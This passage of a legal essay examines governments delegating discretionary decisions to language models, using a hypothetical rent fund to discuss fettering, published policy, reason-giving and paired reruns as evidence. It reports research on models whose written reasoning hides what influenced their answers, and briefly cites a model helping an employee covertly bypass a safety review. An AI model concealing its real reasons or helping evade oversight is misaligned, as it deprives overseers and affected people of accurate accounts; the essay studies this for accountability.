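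Other duties may help where a statute divides a decision among several people. According to testimony that McMahon cites, a humanities grant application normally went through peer reviewers, agency staff and a council of private citizens before it reached the chairperson. Chairs followed the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time because they trusted the earlier review. If one model with one instruction wrote the reviews, the staff advice and the council's recommendation, every stage would still formally take place, but none would be an independent check on the others. A claimant could argue that the council never made the recommendation the statute requires.

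In England, if one minister's office wrote the instruction for a model that exercised another minister's discretion, a court could object that that office had dictated the decision, as in *Lavender*. American law gives weaker grounds for this objection. If the president is entitled to control all executive power, putting his preferences into an agency's model looks like ordinary supervision, unless it violates a statute or the Constitution.

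Central control also changes who suffers from mistakes. Williams points out that an automated system with a lower error rate than a human official may still harm more people because it makes many more decisions. The errors may also fall on the same people each time. Suppose 40 officers each get 6% of cases wrong in different ways, while the model gets 3% wrong, nearly all of them cases where an employer's letter is in Portuguese. A tenant with such a letter who applies again no longer has the chance of getting a different officer.

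A widespread error can also be harder to remedy. Sales notes that English courts can refuse a remedy even when a decision was unlawful, and have sometimes cited harmful consequences for the public as one reason. He suggests that judges could design orders that give a public body time to repair an expensive, generally effective system instead of scrapping it. That is sensible for a small fault, but if the fault is an instruction that makes the system refuse nearly everyone, the city can restore the old text in minutes and should get no extra time to do so.

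### Treating the instruction as a policy

A system instruction, like a threshold, should count as a policy whenever its wording can change what people receive. No court seems to have worked out what follows from this, but existing duties supply much of the answer.

After *Lumba*, the city would probably have to publish the parts a tenant needs to make her case. The requirement for a professional's letter is an obvious example, since she has only 14 days to get one. The city could reasonably withhold a passage on how to spot forged payslips. It should not be able to publish lenient guidance for tenants while giving the model a stricter version.

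The instruction must also leave a real chance of an exception. It could tell the model to refer any relevant fact the instruction does not cover to an officer with the power to pay. The city should then record how often the model does this and what the officer decides. If none of 10,000 tenants received an exception, a court would have good reason to doubt that the chance was real.

Somebody with legal authority has to adopt the text. In the rent fund, that means the director or an officer she can lawfully authorise. A supplier's engineer may draft the wording, but should not decide what counts as serious hardship. Williams argues that public bodies must make the real policy choices about which factors matter, even if that means getting involved in a system's design before they buy it. The approver's name should appear on the instruction. In the humanities case, the judge could treat ChatGPT's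 classifications as the government's own partly because the evidence showed that DOGE had written the prompt.

Finally, the city should keep a log of changes to the system's instructions. English law has no general duty to keep one for software, but the duty of candour achieves little if the public body can't say which instruction it was using. The log should contain the full text of each version, who approved it and when. It should also record which version of the model was running, because a supplier's update can change the decisions that the same instructions produce.

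The log would be more useful if the city reran a fixed set of old applications before each change and recorded how many results differed. If it had done this with the scoring tool in March, the director would have seen a large rise in refusals before she refused anyone. She could still have gone ahead, but there would have been a record that she knew what the new threshold would do.

### The French ruling on self-learning algorithms

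France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), reviewed a data protection bill that would let public authorities make more decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. Challengers argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, officials would not know which rules they were applying and could not publish them.

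The court upheld the provision on 12 June 2018, but on strict terms. It reasoned that the algorithm would assess each person using rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance, so the government was not giving up its power to make rules. An authority may rely exclusively on an algorithm only under three conditions:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main features. If secrecy prevents the authority from disclosing how it works, it cannot be the sole basis for the decision.
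- The person must be able to ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how the algorithm handled their case. The court concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

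That ban does not necessarily cover a language model. Most deployed models do not change their internal parameters as they handle cases, so the rent fund's model would not be revising itself in that sense. A supplier's update would need the city's validation. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) is less clearly outside the ban if it keeps notes for later use. An agent that recorded "letters from this employer are unreliable" and used that note the next month would arguably have changed its own rules.

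The ban on sensitive data may be a bigger obstacle. Letters about hardship often mention illness. A model that reads the whole file, as the argument from flexibility requires, would therefore process health data in many cases and could not be the sole decision-maker. The city could remove the medical details first, but they might be the tenant's best reason for an exception.

Defining criteria in advance also conflicts with staying open to unforeseen facts. If the instruction says only "pay tenants in serious hardship", most of the standard comes from the model. If it defines hardship in 40 clauses, the city knows much better what it has adopted, but the model has less room to respond to the payroll failure. The best compromise is probably to define criteria for ordinary cases and send the rest to a person. In France, the right to have the authority reconsider a decision partly serves this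 purpose, at least for people who use it.

### Current rules for governments that use AI agents

Most general rules on government AI that are relevant to agents do not mention fettering. Covilla explains that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor specifically regulates automated discretionary decisions. For high-risk systems, the Act requires safeguards such as human oversight, transparency and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter is more relevant because it calls for legislation to authorise automated discretionary decisions.

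In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on AI used as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to test such systems before use, monitor them, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Because it covers actions as well as decisions, it should apply to many AI agents. But agencies can waive some of the requirements, and the White House can replace the memorandum at any time, so it is a weak protection against a president who wants more control.

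An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it let suppliers demonstrate neutrality by disclosing their system prompts. Disclosure helps the government check what instructions a supplier has given a model, but the order gives the public no right to see any instructions the agency then adds.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could build government systems that obey court orders automatically or report suspected abuses to Congress. They leave open how to define an AI agent and when human friction is essential to liberty. Rozenshtein has suggested that the executive branch should need authorisation from Congress before using the most capable systems. He doubts this will happen soon, because a president could veto such a bill.

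## Whether reason-giving duties can constrain more capable AI

The letters that the rent fund's language model writes would probably satisfy most duties to give reasons. Each letter describes the tenant's circumstances, cites true facts from her file and connects them to the statute. When people wrote letters like these, courts could learn something from them because it was hard to write a good letter for a bad decision, but a model can do so much more easily.

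### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

A stated reason can justify a decision by citing facts and rules that support it. It can also identify what caused the decision, meaning a factor that would have changed the outcome had it been different. If an officer refuses a tenant money for her arrears because she earns enough to clear them, and would have paid her if she earned less, a sentence about her earnings gives both the justification and the cause. If he refuses her because he is in a foul mood and notices her earnings afterwards, the same sentence justifies the refusal but gives the wrong cause.

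People are often bad at explaining what caused their decisions. Williams points out that human decision-makers act on hunches and prejudices, and cites a 2018 study of juvenile court judges whose decisions were affected by how their favourite football team had played. Probably no judge mentioned this in a ruling, and some may not have been aware of it.

Having to write a justification can constrain a human official's decision. An officer who has to write out his reasons sometimes finds that the file doesn't support the result he had in mind. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The officer also signs the decision letter and may have to defend it to a manager. The bar on post hoc rationalisation rests on the assumption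 that reasons given at the time of a decision are better evidence of its cause than reasons given later. If a model produces the decision and the letter seconds apart, a court can infer very little from the timing.

### A good letter for either outcome

Given a tenant's file, a capable model can write a sound letter granting the money or a sound letter refusing it. Ascher expects models to produce weak but plausible arguments when a user openly or implicitly directs them to. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declines to make objectively wrong legal arguments when its system prompt tells it to be candid. This helps with questions that have a right answer, but it does little to constrain a discretion like the housing director's, where paying and refusing are often both lawful and either letter can be written without saying anything false.

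Two 2025 papers on AI-written judgments reached different results. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, people and chatbots drafted judgments in a hypothetical consumer dispute, and the chatbots' drafts scored higher on key measures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, models attempted the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board, and their written judgments had misplaced reasoning and cited provisions that do not exist. The Polish task was more specialised, which may explain the difference. Models have also improved a lot since then.

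More capable AI makes laundering harder to catch. A court can detect a made-up provision by looking it up. ChatGPT's grant rationales were so poor that they became evidence against the officials who used them. With the same prompt, a better model might have produced a plausible objection to every project, leaving the plaintiffs with less evidence.

Some agencies want models to write their reasons. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that most of what goes into a regulation's preamble is "word salad". An American agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose a rule, and courts rely on that explanation when they apply *State Farm*. The presenter typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what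 looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing, which would mean that Gemini had written reasons for a rule nobody had yet made.

Other agencies use AI earlier in the process. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether people who comment on a proposed rule support it. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, models' typical mistakes resemble the errors listed in *State Farm*, such as overlooking an important aspect of the problem. The *State Farm* test should therefore work well against a careless model, but it is less useful against one that reads the evidence accurately and is instructed to reach a particular answer.

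A British asylum caseworker can give honest reasons for a decision without knowing what shaped them. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes two Home Office tools that summarise asylum interviews and answer questions about policy on particular countries. In the department's own pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. If a summary leaves out that a claimant was tortured, the caseworker may sincerely write that she gave no evidence of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them find information in interview records and policy. This may be right about who decides, but the caseworker could still decide without knowing about the torture.

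Official policy is also an unreliable guide to where AI has been used. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing from Canada's immigration department, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. Yet a newspaper column by Powell (2026) accepts as true a news story about a permanent residence refusal that involved AI. In that case, from February 2026, the department told Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University, that her job duties did not match, a reason she could at least check against her own file.

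### How often models disclose what influenced them

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text the user may not see. If this text reliably recorded what drove the answer, a court could simply ask for it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

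Those models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was that they had given the same answer before. An agency's instruction to lean towards refusal seems more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answers, though Young did not test such instructions.

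The higher overall rate does not show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the increase. Classifying the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The gap between the hidden reasoning and the visible answer matters more for a refused tenant. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same experiments in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not. The figure was 93% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The counts are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but they suggest that the letter a tenant receives is a poor guide to the cause of a refusal.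 The hidden reasoning is a better one, if the city has kept it.

Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from a hardship file, and the strongest closed models may behave differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that works out a benefit from 26 payslips probably needs its intermediate steps, but it doesn't need them to lean towards refusal whenever the evidence is mixed.

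An expert could change a model's written reasoning to check whether it affected the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats written reasoning as necessary only if altering it alters the answer, and uses this test to separate real reasoning from rationalisation after the fact. If the expert rewrote the rent fund model's notes to favour the tenant and the model still refused her, the notes had probably not produced the refusal.

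Looking inside the model is less promising for now. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They asked another AI system to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers learned much more by making the edit and running the model again. In one case, they traced a model's decision to help an employee covertly get round a safety review to a line in its system instruction telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold", an effect that a judge reading the line would probably not have guessed.

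### One thousand files under two instructions

The same method could expose a laundered choice in the rent fund. All the figures in this example are invented.

Since the spring, the fund's model has worked under instruction A, which is to pay tenants in serious hardship if a grant is likely to keep them in their homes. In September the director creates instruction B by adding one sentence: "Where the evidence is mixed, give weight to protecting the fund." A housing charity later goes to court, and an expert runs the same 1,000 files under both versions. The model approves 620 under A and 410 under B.

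In every refusal letter, the model cites true facts about the applicant. One tenant fell behind on her rent when her employer failed to pay her for two months. She is being paid again, but she missed three payments two years ago and has £40 in savings. Under A, the model writes that a single failure by her employer caused the arrears and that she can now pay her rent. Under B, it writes that she has fallen behind before and could not absorb another shock. A judge who saw either letter alone would probably accept it, and the tenant could not tell from her letter that the director had added a sentence.

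Matching the results file by file gives this table.

| | Approved under B | Refused under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved under A | 400 | 220 | 620 |
| Refused under A | 10 | 370 | 380 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The net loss of 210 approvals consists of 220 tenants who lost a grant and 10 who gained one. Both runs used the same model, files and statute, so only the added sentence or chance can explain the difference. To measure chance, the expert runs instruction A again. The model approves 618 files, with 13 tenants losing a grant and 11 gaining one. Chance therefore changes the outcome of about two dozen files, in roughly equal numbers each way, and cannot plausibly explain 220 losses and only 10 gains.

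Of the 590 tenants refused under B, 370 were also refused under A. The letters do not distinguish those 370 from the 220 affected by the new sentence.

One run under each instruction is not enough to settle a particular tenant's case. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses for each version of a prompt. If the model approves the tenant with the payroll problem in 27 of 30 runs under instruction A and 4 of 30 under B, the sentence is very probably why she was refused. If it approves another tenant in 16 runs under A and 14 under B, the sentence made little difference to him, but the city would still struggle to defend a refusal that another run might have reversed. Human officers also disagree about marginal cases, so a court might tolerate some of this inconsistency.

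The expert could also test whether the letters give useful advice. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models to explain refusals under fixed rules, including US benefit and housing rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

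When several reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason still left the person unable to succeed by changing what the explanation cited. The frontier models did far better overall, citing enough for some change to work in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons. A strong AI judge did not catch the failures when asked whether the explanation was correct, but it did when asked whether acting on it would work.

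Arunkumar V could calculate the results exactly because fixed rules decided them. In the rent fund, the expert would have to change the fact cited in the letter, such as by adding £1,000 if the reason was a lack of savings, and rerun the file. Suppose that in 150 of the 220 cases the model refuses again but gives a different reason. Together with the comparison of the two instructions, this would suggest that the model was generating reasons for refusals that the director's sentence had already made likely. It would not prove that the first letters were false, since a tenant's case can have several weaknesses.

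The claimant would still need a legal objection to the sentence, for example that the city had applied a policy it was required to publish.

### The evidence a court would need

The rent fund comparison works only if the court can obtain all of the following:

1. The full instruction in force when the city decided, and the version before it. This includes any text that the supplier adds. Without the earlier version, the expert could only guess which sentences to remove.
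2. The version of the model, which the city's change log should show, and its settings, including the one that controls randomness.
3. The logs of what the model received and wrote, including summaries from other tools, any hidden reasoning and later edits by staff. If a summary had dropped the employer's letter, a rerun with the original file would miss the problem.
4. The power to order reruns, on files that the expert chooses and with the number of repeats fixed in advance. If the city ran its own tests and chose which to report, it could keep going until it found files on which the two instructions hardly differed.

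The director's own test results would also be valuable. If she had tried six wordings and adopted the one under which the fewest tenants were paid, that would be stronger evidence of her purpose than any letter the model wrote.

English procedure could allow for some of this. Sales notes that a court has suggested expert evidence may be relevant where a claimant alleges "a serious technical error" in the reasoning behind a decision, and he thinks challenges to automated decisions are likely to qualify. The September sentence fits that description poorly, because the model did exactly what the director wanted.

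Another route is *Tameside* (1977), which requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. Sales suggests this duty could include examining a system for bias. It could arguably also require the director to find out what a new instruction would do before she used it. The city would then have to produce its own comparison or admit it had not made one.

Someone also has to bring the cases together, because if 220 tenants sued separately, each judge would see only one plausible letter. Sales points out that English courts have no formal process for jointly examining claims that involve the same algorithm, and suggests pilot cases or group litigation.

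The Canadian ruling in *Mehrara* shows how a court can reject evidence of how an officer reached a decision. The applicants wanted the visa officer's working notes from the spreadsheet tool Chinook. Justice Battista replied that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to the assessment of reasons, as Administrative Law Matters reports. He also held that a court can tell whether an officer considered the evidence by checking whether the reasons analyse it. That is a fair inference about a busy officer, who is unlikely to write two careful paragraphs about a document that made no difference to him, but a poor one about a model, which can generate those paragraphs with little computation even if the document made no difference to its decision.

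Battista warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case. Administrative Law Matters concludes that people who want to know how governments use technology should put more effort into information requests and law reform.

### Secrecy, retired models and cost

Information requests have had limited success so far. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office refused to release the prompts behind its asylum tools, does not tell claimants when it uses them, and had its experts check only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The group campaigns against the tools, but it drew these findings from ministers' answers and official responses. Open Rights Group's *New report* says officials routinely cite national security to resist requests about AI in immigration. In the United States,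 Democracy Forward sued for records about using AI to rewrite regulations after the government acknowledged its requests but did not provide the information.

Secrecy of this kind is a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the model. Sales distinguishes systems that nobody can fully understand from systems whose owners deliberately conceal how they work. An expert can rerun a model without understanding its internal workings. Another post on Notice & Comment observes that agencies are unlikely to know fully how a contractor trained the model they use, but this doesn't matter much either. The expert cannot start, however, if the city withholds the instruction.

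The tenants' privacy is a better reason for restricting access, because the files contain bank statements and medical letters. The expert could run the comparison on the city's computers and give the court only the totals, with individual results going to the tenants concerned.

Suppliers also withdraw old models, and can easily do so before a lawsuit ends. Suppose only a successor is available, and it approves 640 files under A and 560 under B. The difference is in the same direction, but the city could argue that the old model responded to the sentence differently, and it might be right. The city could have avoided the problem by using a model it could store, paying for continued access, or saving a paired run when it changed the instruction. If it did none of these, a court should be reluctant to let it benefit from the missing evidence.

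The computing is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues give prices of $5 per million tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and $25 per million that it writes. If the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each application, one run costs 4.5 cents. Running 1,000 applications under two instructions would then cost $90, and repeating every run 30 times would cost $2,700. The lawyers and experts would cost far more, particularly if the city fought over access.

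### When a justification is enough

Defenders of AI decisions can reply that the law has always accepted justifications without a full account of causes. After *Morgan*, American officials rarely have to testify about what they were thinking, and appeal courts don't check whether something irrelevant, such as a football result, influenced a judge. Requiring a causal account from software would hold it to a standard that no official meets. People could also lose the speed and consistency that software offers.

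This reply is right about many decisions. Where a published points table fixes the outcome, a correct total is correct however the city reached it. Where a tribunal rehears a tenant's case and can make its own decision, the cause of the original refusal hardly matters to her, though it still matters to tenants who never appeal. The reply also holds for the ordinary quirks of individual officials. One officer's bad mood affects a few people and nobody planned it, so looking for it in every case would be intrusive and seldom find anything.

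It is much weaker where the cause is part of what makes a decision unlawful. If the director acted for an improper purpose, discriminated or let someone else dictate the result, a well-written letter is no defence. Her September sentence is also very unlike a bad mood, because she chose it, it applied to every file at once, and the city can measure its effect for about $90. Courts have accepted not knowing what influenced a human official partly because they had no good way to find out.

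This standard would be no stricter than the one for people. If the director had sent the same sentence to 40 officers in a secret memo, a court that learned of the memo would want to know what effect it had, even if all 590 letters were plausible.

The city could address much of the concern without explaining how its model works. It could tell each refused tenant: "Since 12 September, our policy has been to give weight to protecting the fund where the evidence is mixed." The tenant could show this to a housing charity, which could ask what the policy had been before that date. A court would still need the paired run to find out whether the tenant was refused the grant because of that policy.
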